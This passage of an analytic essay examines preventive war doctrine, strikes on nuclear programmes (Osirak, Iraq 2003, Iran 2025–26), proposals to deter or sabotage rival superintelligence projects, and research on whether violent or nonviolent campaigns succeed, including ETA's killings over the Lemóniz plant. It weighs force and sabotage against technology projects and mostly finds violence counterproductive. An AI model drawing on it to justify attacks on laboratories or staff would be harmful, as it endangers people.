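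A state uses pre-emptive force against an attack that is about to happen, and preventive force against a threat that may arise later. The American military defines a preventive war as one that a state starts because it thinks conflict is inevitable, though not imminent, and that waiting would be riskier. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz objects that nobody can be certain what an opponent will do, and that acting on the belief that war is inevitable easily brings it about, because a country under attack will usually fight back.

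Politicians tend to prefer the word "pre-emption", which sounds more like self-defence. In his 2002 National Security Strategy, President George W. Bush promised to act pre-emptively "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack", which describes prevention. The strategist Colin Gray complained that such misuse of the term had caused great confusion.

The usual test for pre-emption comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was carrying men and supplies to Canadian rebels. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later rejected Britain's claim of self-defence, writing that Britain would have to show a danger that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" and no time to deliberate.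 Lawyers have since adopted his standard as a rule. A threat that may take ten years to develop fails it almost by definition.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 looks stricter still. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. Read literally, this rules out every first strike, but many lawyers think the word "inherent" keeps Webster's exception in force. Posner and Sykes (2004) write in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* that, in practice, people usually understand self-defence to mean defence against an imminent threat. They modelled the decision to attack "rogue" states and argued that the exception should be wider under certain conditions.

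The Charter also lets the Security Council authorise force against a threat to the peace, so a preventive war is not always illegal. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, and they are among the countries most likely to build a dangerous technology.

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's test too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met this standard in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops near its border. He rejected preventive wars, traditionally fought to stop a rival from growing stronger, because he did not consider growing strength a threat in itself.

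Walzer also defended an exception he called "supreme emergency", a phrase of Winston Churchill's. If a country faces imminent defeat by an enemy as monstrous as Nazi Germany, its leaders may kill innocent people, which is normally forbidden. He thought this might excuse Britain's early bombing of German cities, but not the raids that continued after the worst danger had passed. The exception concerns what leaders may do during a war, not when they may start one. Still, people who fear extinction can reasonably ask why a danger that excuses burning a city would not excuse one raid on a laboratory. Walzer would have to answer that the danger must be close as well as terrible. He did not apply this requirement very strictly, since he accepted nuclear deterrence as a response to a supreme emergency that had become permanent.

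### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

Between his two prison terms, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war. He went to prison in 1918 for an article he wrote while campaigning against the First World War, and again in 1961, at eighty-nine, for encouraging illegal protests against nuclear weapons.

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Russell expected an arms race to end in a war that would destroy civilisation, and thought that only a world government with overwhelming military force could prevent it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traced what Russell said and wrote about the problem:

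| Date | Occasion | Russell's position |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Private letter | Only an American war on Russia could save the world, but he would not dream of advocating it |
| October 1945 | Magazine article | If Russia refused to join a world confederation, war would be justifiable |
| December 1947 | Speech in London | An alliance should tell Russia to join or face war, and Russia would probably give in |
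| March 1948 | Magazine article | The West should make the threat, but he had no opinion on whether it would work |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | The West should make the threat, but Russia would probably not yield without war |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | If Soviet aggression continued, war before Russia had the bomb would be better than war afterwards, or submission |

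His argument for an early war depends on how much of the danger that war would have removed. Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed ten million people, while a later nuclear war would kill a billion. If the early war ended the danger for good, it would kill fewer people on average as long as the later war was more than 1% likely. Few people at the time would have put the chance that low, so it is easy to see why the argument appealed to him. But if the early war removed only a tenth of the danger, the later war would have to be more than 10% likely for the early war to save lives on average. The United States had about fifty atomic bombs in 1948, which did not guarantee a quick victory, and the victors would then have had to stop every other country from building a bomb.

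Historians disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins thinks that Russell did so conditionally, but that in public he nearly always expected the Soviet Union to give way, so he was not recommending a policy that he believed would lead to war. The letter to Marseille is the exception. Blitz prefers to say that Russell "conditionally threatened" war to prevent it, and compares him to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession. Perkins replied that he did not much care about the label. The philosopher Douglas Lackey was more critical, arguing that an ultimatum demanding that a country give up its sovereignty is hardly different from a plain call for war.

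Even people who heard Russell disagreed about what he had said. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, was a pupil at Westminster School in 1948 and remembered him recommending a nuclear attack on humanitarian grounds. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten the "if" that made the recommendation conditional. Russell added to the confusion by calling the story "a Communist invention" in 1953 and then telling the BBC in 1959 that it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it".

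Blitz is right that threatening a war is different from wanting one. But the condition matters morally only to the extent that the other side is likely to comply, and by May 1948 Russell doubted that it would. He also understood that he could not merely bluff, saying in the 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", a problem Kavka later analysed. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1947 that public threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down even when they wanted to. According to Blitz, Russell never answered Kennan.

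The Soviet bomb ended any hope of a short war, but Russell still supported building the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent until tests in the mid-1950s showed how destructive it was. In 1955 he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto urging governments to settle their disputes peacefully. He became the first president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in 1958, and in 1960 he helped found the Committee of 100, which organised mass sit-ins.

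Russell believed throughout that a few wars are justified and most are not, and he changed his policy because the expected results of war had changed. His later protests are therefore weak evidence that threatening a preventive war is wrong in principle. His earlier forecasts are more instructive. At Westminster School he considered a small war soon, a large war later, and submission. As Perkins points out, he left out peaceful coexistence, although he had sketched something like it in 1945. The two sides did coexist until the Soviet Union collapsed, with some luck and several frightening moments. Anyone who proposes to attack while a first strike is still possible should have to explain why coexistence could not happen again.

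### Who should decide

Russell asked whether one particular war would do more good than harm. In *Preventive War* (2004), the American legal philosopher David Luban asked what would happen if every state accepted the rule behind such a war. He feared that a general permission to attack growing threats would make wars frequent, because two rivals could each use it to justify attacking the other. India and Pakistan came close to this in the 1980s. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack Pakistan's main enrichment plant, but India dropped the plan at the last minute. Pakistani officials also considered attacking Indian sites.

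Luban defended a more limited doctrine, allowing preventive war only against "rogue states" that are acquiring weapons of mass destruction. He defined a rogue state as one with a militaristic government, an ideology that favours violence, a record of using it, and a growing capacity to do serious harm. Luban (2016), a Russian translation of his article's central sections, excludes threats to a country's rising standard of living. It also excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions, because otherwise the doctrine would justify too many wars.

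Shue (2005) read the article as largely a defence of Bush's policy. Luban's doctrine is narrower than Bush's, but Iraq shows why a critic might worry. Saddam Hussein had invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons on his own citizens, so nobody doubted that he was militaristic and violent. The remaining question was whether he was rearming, and the public had to rely on secret intelligence from governments that wanted to attack him.

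In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) were more concerned with who judges the evidence. They argued that preventive war can be justified only within institutions that hold states accountable, both those that want to attack and those that object. A government would have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial inquiry after the war. If the inquiry found that the threat had not existed, the government would face penalties. States that had blocked action against a real threat would also be held accountable. If a veto stopped the Council from acting, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under the same rules.

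This is a better answer than Luban's to the problem of self-serving judgement, because a government with weak evidence would risk a penalty by attacking. But nobody could force a superpower to accept one. After the invasion of Iraq, American and British inquiries found that the intelligence had been badly wrong, yet neither country faced international penalties. The scheme might still influence governments that need allies, but it would least restrain the strongest states, which are the most able to start preventive wars.

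### What earlier strikes achieved

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it. A history of violent conflict between two countries made either much more likely. A later team that reran the analysis got the same figure for this effect, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. These findings suggest that governments attack the programmes of countries they already fear, which may not be the most dangerous programmes. The findings do not show whether attacks work.

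In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two strikes outside an existing war, both by Israel. Governments have more often considered such a strike and decided against it. Fuhrmann's cases include American plans against China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and an Indian plan against Pakistan. All three targets went on to build nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war. This is some evidence that governments overestimated the danger of restraint, though three countries over a few decades cannot show that the danger was small.

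**Osirak.** On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that had not yet begun operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed he was preventing another Holocaust. His fear had some basis, since Saddam Hussein had repeatedly told aides that he needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, as the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* recounts. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. The Security Council unanimously condemned it.

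For years many people regarded the Osirak raid as proof that a preventive strike could work with little loss. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, still credits the raid with a long delay, although it wrongly says that nobody was hurt. But using new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been "directionless and disorganized" before the raid. International inspectors and French staff were due to watch the reactor, which was poorly suited to making weapons. She wrote in the Huffington Post in May 2010 (quoted in the New Statesman) that three months after the raid, Iraq set up a secret programme with its own staff and ample money.

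Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, called the attack's effects mixed. It forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, but it also set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, and ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, saw no evidence of any delay. Hussein might have started a secret programme even if Israel had left the reactor alone. But the raid did not end his ambition, and it moved the work to places that inspectors did not know about. His invasion of Kuwait led to the 1991 war, which damaged the programme, and inspectors then dismantled what the bombing had missed.

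Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 had a better result, since Syria never rebuilt it. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, offers a possible explanation. A country early in its nuclear program may find rebuilding too expensive, whereas one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. The hypothesis is based on very few cases, but it led her to warn in 2011 that an attack on Iran might lead it to build a bomb sooner.

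**Iraq in 2003.** The Bush administration justified the invasion of Iraq largely as a way to keep weapons of mass destruction from Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors had to leave before the invasion began later that month. American teams then searched the country and found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

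About 4,500 American soldiers died in the war. Amy Hagopian and colleagues surveyed Iraqi households and estimated in 2013 that the war and its consequences had caused roughly half a million deaths by 2011, with a wide margin of error. The war achieved no delay to weigh against those deaths, because Iraq had no programme to delay. Hussein might have started again once sanctions ended, as a defender of the war can argue, but that was a reason to keep the inspectors who were already in the country.

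The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that after Iraq it would be "close to impossible" to build a consensus for another preventive war. It may have been right about the consensus, but another preventive war followed anyway.

**Iran.** Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted frequent inspections and strict limits on its uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in bombs. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in. The twelve-day campaign "destroyed or badly damaged" every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that Iran had only just declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's government reported more than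 a thousand deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel.

Estimates of the delay varied. A leaked American intelligence assessment suggested a few months, the Pentagon said one to two years, and President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". Fuhrmann and Kreps had argued in 2012 that strikes were unlikely to do lasting damage because Iran had spread out its facilities and had the expertise to rebuild them. But in late 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

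Grossi's inspectors, however, have not been able to visit those sites. Before the attacks they inspected Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then they have lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they were due to visit the new Isfahan plant on the day Israel attacked and still do not know exactly where it is. Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can rule out a secret bomb, though Libnanews rightly adds that missing inspections are not evidence of one.

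The first campaign did not settle the matter even for the United States and Israel, which began a second war on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump again said the purpose was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. Heavy fighting died down in April, but talks on nuclear limits never properly started. Iran now says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war is permanently over and the United States has met its conditions. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

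Supporters of the strikes can fairly say that Iran still has no known nuclear weapon, has much less equipment for making one, and chose to exclude the inspectors. But that choice was easy to foresee, so it counts against the decision to attack. The Arms Control Association's article had warned that without inspectors, countries that attacked Iran might have to do it again, "perhaps multiple times". A preventive strike may be justified if it gives countries time to reach an agreement, but the strikes on Iran have so far made an agreement harder to reach, even though they gained time.

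### Threats against AI projects

In *Existential Risks* (2002), an influential early paper on threats to humanity's survival, Nick Bostrom argued for extending the use of preventive force to new technologies. He imagined a laboratory developing advanced nanotechnology that others would soon copy and somebody would eventually use to destroy the biosphere. Most countries would accept controls until defences were ready. If one refused, and persuasion and pressure failed, he thought other states should use force, even without a worldwide consensus. He called this pre-emptive, though the usual term is preventive. He wanted the force to be no greater than necessary, and suggested compensating innocent people in the target country. He also wanted the public to discuss the possibility early, because democracies might otherwise wait for a disaster to demonstrate the danger, and that disaster could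 kill everyone.

Given those assumptions, his conclusion is hard to reject. Bostrom also claimed that a government's decision to go ahead with such a technology should count as aggression even if it had attacked nobody, which settles the hardest question by definition. Luban's limited doctrine would probably not cover most such governments, since the feared disaster would usually be an accident. A supporter of Bostrom could reply that this makes no difference to the victims. But that reasoning would let any government treat a neighbour's risky laboratory as a reason for war.

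AI would also be a difficult case for Buchanan and Keohane's inquiry. Inspectors can search an invaded country for weapons and report whether they existed, but inspectors examining the damaged computers after an attack on an AI project could probably never establish whether the system would have escaped control. A government that attacked for bad reasons would therefore be nearly as safe from penalties as one that had prevented a catastrophe.

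*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states use threats to deter one another from building superintelligence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would expect either to fall under its power or to die in an accident, so they would sabotage the project, first covertly and, if that failed, perhaps by open attack. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply. They thought the great powers were already close to this position, and that stating the threats clearly would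 make a misunderstanding less likely.

The threat is much milder than the one Russell had in mind. Sabotage that ruins a computation may injure nobody, and a government can intend it without intending to kill innocent people, the intention that gave rise to Kavka's paradox. If rivals are going to sabotage each other anyway, rules that limit the damage are a kind of harm reduction. But Article 2(4) forbids both the threat and the use of force, and an open attack on another country's data centre would legally start a war and quite possibly lead to one in practice.

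Critics have concentrated on the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned soon after the paper appeared. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under the AI proposal, a state would have to strike before anything had happened, based on an estimate of its rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold called this an "observability problem". AI researchers themselves disagree about which advances matter, and a rival state's intelligence service will know less than they do. That state may attack an ordinary project on weak evidence, or wait for clear evidence until it is too late to act.

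Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that deterrence need not be perfect, because a government may hold back if it only suspects that its rivals are watching. That is plausible for very large projects, which are hard to hide, but less so once somebody has carried out the threat. After Osirak, Iraq hid its programme, and after June 2025 Iran shut the inspectors out. A state whose AI project had been attacked would have similar reasons to move the work to a secret site and guard it more closely, and its rivals would then know less about it. To make the threats dependable, the great powers would have to let each other inspect their largest projects and agree on what counts as going too far, which would mean negotiating much of the treaty that the threats were supposed to replace.

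## Whether violent or nonviolent campaigns succeed more often

There are only a handful of precedents for bombing a foreign reactor, but there have been several hundred mass movements, and political scientists have counted how often they succeeded. In the best-known count, which members of Stop AI liked to cite, nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. The strategic case for refusing violence depends on that count being roughly right and on it applying to campaigns against a technology.

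### How Chenoweth and Stephan counted

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth had attended a workshop in 2006 and suspected that the famous successes of civil resistance were outliers. Stephan, another participant, challenged Chenoweth to design a proper test, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

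They built the two halves of the list differently. For the nonviolent half, they searched the literature on civil resistance, checked each case against other sources, and asked experts which campaigns were wrongly described or missing. Most of the violent half came from an existing database of civil wars, which includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They classed a campaign that used both methods as violent if it had committed a significant amount of violence.

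A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Winning some autonomy instead of independence counted as a limited success. Chenoweth now normally requires a campaign to have won within a year of its peak, so the Indian independence campaign counts as only a partial success.

Stephan and Chenoweth argue that more people will join a movement that doesn't ask them to kill, that a government loses support when it shoots unarmed people, and that officials and soldiers change sides more easily when the other side is not trying to kill them. Their results only partly support this. Among campaigns that the government repressed violently, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed outright. But they found no significant effect of nonviolent methods on the likelihood of large-scale defections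 by the security forces. The study's evidence that nonviolent campaigns won more often is therefore stronger than its evidence for why they did.

### The decline since 2010

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns. The overall gap hardly changed, but both methods have done much worse in recent years:

| Campaigns | Nonviolent successes | Violent successes |
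|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019, finished campaigns only | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded most often in the 1990s, when 65% achieved their goals. Chenoweth attributes the decline since then mainly to changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can now gather a large crowd through social media without first building an organisation that could run a long strike. More than half of recent nonviolent campaigns also had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Governments have adapted too, for example by provoking protesters into violence and removing officers whose loyalty they doubt.

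The decline has also weakened the popular rule of thumb that a government nearly always yields once 3.5% of the population takes part in a campaign. Harvard Magazine notes that movements in Bahrain and Brunei passed that level and failed. In the United States, 3.5% would be nearly 12 million people.

The success rate of armed campaigns fell even more steeply than that of nonviolent ones, whose advantage grew from about two to one to about four to one. The figures therefore don't support turning to violence out of impatience with peaceful methods. They don't cover the years since 2019. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists a version that runs to 2021 but gives no release date.

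### Whether the gap shows that nonviolence works better

People do not choose their methods at random. If they take up arms mainly where the government is ruthless and secure, violent campaigns will fail more often even if violence works just as well as nonviolence under the same conditions.

Differences in the governments that campaigns face could explain the whole gap in success rates, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that campaigns succeed 60% of the time against weak governments and 15% of the time against strong ones, whether or not they use violence. If 80% of nonviolent campaigns and 25% of violent ones face weak governments, then 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones will succeed. These match the actual success rates for 1900 to 2019, although the choice of method has no effect in the example.

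Chenoweth replies that the advantage remains after adjusting for the type of regime, its military capacity and its use of repression. According to *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, one of Chenoweth and Stephan's main conclusions was that nonviolent campaigns did just as well against more repressive regimes as against less repressive ones. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because researchers can adjust only for what they can measure, and people there at the time may have known things about their government that aren't in any database.

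The strongest challenge came in April 2026, when Crabtree and Holbein (2026) published *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, a re-examination of Chenoweth and Stephan's (2011) book, which expanded on their earlier article. They report that the book misstated some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that other results change under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the data provide "no clear basis" for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They also found no evidence that nonviolence backfires.

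Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables that same month. In August they called the evidence for nonviolent resistance "surprisingly strong" in the title of a paper. Both new papers are working papers, and the dispute may take years to settle. For now, it seems safest to treat the two-to-one ratio as a fair description of the recorded campaigns, but to be much less sure that the choice of method caused it.

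The record may also be skewed. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged in 2008 that nonviolent campaigns that governments crush early are rarely recorded, and called this their study's main limitation. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the book's findings and then used simulations to measure how sensitive they were to overlooked cases. Of every hundred recorded nonviolent campaigns, 53 succeeded. To bring that rate down to the 26% recorded for violent campaigns, historians would have to have missed about 104 failed nonviolent campaigns for every hundred they recorded, and no failed violent ones. That would be a large omission, though many governments are good at suppressing the memory of failed movements.

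Success rates also differ between groups. Borbáth and Dollbaum report that Manekin and Mitts (2022) found that nonviolent campaigns by excluded ethnic minorities succeed less often than other nonviolent campaigns. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) confirms that such groups do worse than privileged ones, but finds that they have done better with nonviolent methods than with violent ones.

Even if Crabtree and Holbein are entirely right, violent and nonviolent campaigns are not morally equal, because violent ones kill many more people. The civil-war database partly guarantees this, since it includes only conflicts with more than a thousand battle deaths. But Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, also found that nonviolent campaigns suffered far fewer deaths per participant. If nobody can show that violence works better, the additional deaths are a sufficient reason to choose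 nonviolence.

### Riots

Some critics accept that unarmed movements succeed more often than guerrilla armies but dispute that those movements were nonviolent. Chenoweth acknowledges that about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns in the longer list had a violent flank. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argued in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that researchers had paid too little attention to "unarmed collective violence", meaning riots in which people fight the police or attack buildings without military weapons. They studied 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004 and found that governments were more likely to liberalise after riots. One of their examples is the Egyptian revolution of 2011, which Western audiences remember as peaceful, although protesters attacked many police stations.

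In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin added campaigns that he thought Chenoweth and Stephan had missed and put those with riots in a separate category. He concluded that these had succeeded at least as often as the strictly nonviolent ones.

These studies make it harder to claim that a movement must keep perfect discipline to win, but they don't show that the riots helped. A government that is losing control will face more riots and make more concessions, and very large crowds are more likely than small ones both to win and to include some people who throw stones. Kadivar and Ketchley's cases also provide no evidence that a small group would succeed by planning to injure particular people. The rioters in Cairo belonged to a mass uprising that was already under way.

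Benjamin Case, a sociologist, has argued from American data that riots do not necessarily drive people away from a movement and can make participants feel more powerful. Martin (2022), in *Towards strategic rioting?*, objects that Case may have chosen the wrong comparison, and doubts that an ordinary peaceful demonstration in the United States counts as nonviolent action. This is a problem for many law-abiding campaigners, since it suggests that their marches are not what Chenoweth and Stephan studied either.

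### How often terrorism achieves its aims

A few people who attack a company or its staff resemble a terrorist group more than a guerrilla army, and terrorist groups have an even worse record. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 organisations that the American government had listed as terrorist, and judged that they had fully achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or 7%. The groups that succeeded had mostly attacked soldiers, while those that mostly attacked civilians consistently failed, even when they wanted something limited, such as a piece of territory.

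Abrahms's explanation is that people infer a group's aims from its actions. If it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy them or their society, and they see no point in making concessions. This would be a serious problem for anyone who attacked technologists to get a treaty, because frightened officials would be more likely to think about the attackers than about the treaty.

The 7% figure probably understates how often terrorism has worked. Abrahms began with groups that were still active in 2001, so he left out groups that had already won and disbanded, such as the Algerian and Zionist groups that fought colonial rule after the Second World War, though he also left out the many that had lost and disappeared. Some of the groups he included failed partly because they had ambitious goals, such as destroying a state or transforming the world, but a worldwide halt to a technology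 is also an ambitious goal.

### What protest does to public opinion

Campaigners in a democracy usually need to persuade voters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied how voters reacted to Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Nonviolent protesters drew the most sympathy when police or white mobs attacked them, because newspapers then wrote about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, which for Wasow includes property damage, coverage shifted towards crime and disorder.

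Riots might happen in places where white voters were already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the riots' effect. After Martin Luther King Jr. was murdered in April 1968, people rioted less where it rained. By comparing wetter and drier places, Wasow estimated that the riots moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to elect Richard Nixon. Rain in April should not affect how people vote in November except through the riots, but the estimate depends on that assumption, and its wide range shows how uncertain it is.

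The Los Angeles riot of 1992, in which about sixty people died, had a different effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools afterward, largely because the riot led more people to register. Many of these voters shared the rioters' grievance or lived near people who did, whereas most of the white voters in Wasow's study watched from a distance. An attack over a technology that has not yet harmed most people would presumably be more like the riots Wasow studied.

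Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Orazani and colleagues combined many experiments in which participants typically read a news report about a protest and then said how much they supported the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), enough to put the typical reader of such a report above about 60% of people who had not read one. Violent protest had an effect of −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), so it may have slightly reduced support, slightly increased it, or had no effect.

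This is weaker evidence against violence than campaigners sometimes suggest, because it shows that violence failed to win people over, not that it clearly drove them away. Participants also read only one article, which is very different from living through months of protest and reprisals. An experimenter cannot frighten participants the way a real attacker might frighten a city, so the method would miss any concessions won through fear. It would also miss the arrests and new police powers that tend to follow violence.

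### Radical flanks

An unpopular violent fringe could still help its movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea of the radical flank effect in the 1980s, when he showed that moderate civil rights organisations received much more money from white donors as Black radicals became more prominent. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates because they preferred to deal with them. Malm's argument for sabotage relies heavily on this history.

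*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants read about the same moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, alongside a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, the moderate group seemed more reasonable by contrast and participants supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

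The finding is evidence against the claim that extremists always damage their cause. But the experiment made it easy to tell the moderate and extreme groups apart. After an actual attack, opponents will say that the moderates inspired it, and many people will not look closely enough to disagree. Support for a moderate group is also not the same as support for its policy. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, including blocking roads and damaging property, reduced support for the movement behind them.

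Evidence from real campaigns is mixed and mostly concerns milder tactics. A survey of the British public before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022 found that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, who published the result in 2024, also found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil identified more with Friends of the Earth. The protest was nonviolent, so the result is better evidence about the effects of disruption than of violence. In 2015, Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock examined 106 nonviolent campaigns and found no sign that an armed struggle alongside a campaign helped it win, and some sign that it kept people from taking part.

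### From toppling governments to stopping a technology

Stephan and Chenoweth left out campaigns for social and economic reform, including the American civil rights movement. Chenoweth says that thousands of campaigns have pursued goals such as women's rights, environmental justice and policy change, but studies those against governments and occupiers because data on them are easier to find. A campaign to restrict a technology would be a reform campaign, and nobody has counted those in the same way.

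Stopping a technology could be easier than overthrowing a government, because a government may give up a profitable industry more readily than its own power, and a parliament can pass a law without any general turning against the president. But it could also be harder, because the technology has to stay stopped in every country, whereas a dictator has to be overthrown only once, in one country.

Some of what helps nonviolent campaigns succeed against governments may also apply to AI companies. Rulers depend on soldiers and civil servants who can refuse to obey, and an AI company depends on engineers, investors and suppliers of chips and electricity. Chenoweth's recent work with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking suggests that a movement can achieve a lot with few people if it wins over the wavering supporters of those in power. Attacking a laboratory's staff seems a poor way to do that, because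 people under threat tend to unite.

But Chenoweth told PolicyCast that there is "no evidence to suggest that nonviolent protests on their own are successful", as opposed to protests combined with strikes, boycotts and other kinds of noncooperation. Stephan and Chenoweth also distinguish nonviolent struggle from lobbying and elections. Most opponents of advanced AI have so far lobbied and held small marches, so their movement bears little resemblance to those in the data. The three hundred people who marched in London in February 2026 were about 0.0004% of the British population.

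### Three campaigns against nuclear plants

Campaigns against nuclear power are a closer match to efforts to prevent catastrophic technological risk. Their members wanted to stop a technology they considered catastrophic, and they faced companies and elected governments that disagreed.

In February 1975, winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, the day after work began. Police soon removed them, but a few days later about 28,000 people gathered at the site, and protesters took it back and stayed until the autumn. Local opponents also sued, and judges stopped construction and later cancelled the permit. A higher court restored the permit in 1982, but by then the state government had lost its enthusiasm. The company never built the plant, and nobody died in the dispute.

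Slower growth in demand for electricity also made the reactor easier to abandon. Occupation did not always work. In 1977 American protesters who admired Wyhl occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 of them. One of Seabrook's two planned reactors opened in 1990 and still operates.

Peaceful opposition was even larger at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast of Spain. In 1977, well over 100,000 people marched in Bilbao against the nuclear plant. ETA, an armed group that wanted Basque independence, then began attacking the site, killing two workers in 1978 and a third in 1979. In 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that the owners demolish the plant, and killed him when they did not. Huge crowds demonstrated against his murder. In May 1982 ETA killed Ángel Pascual, who had taken over the project.

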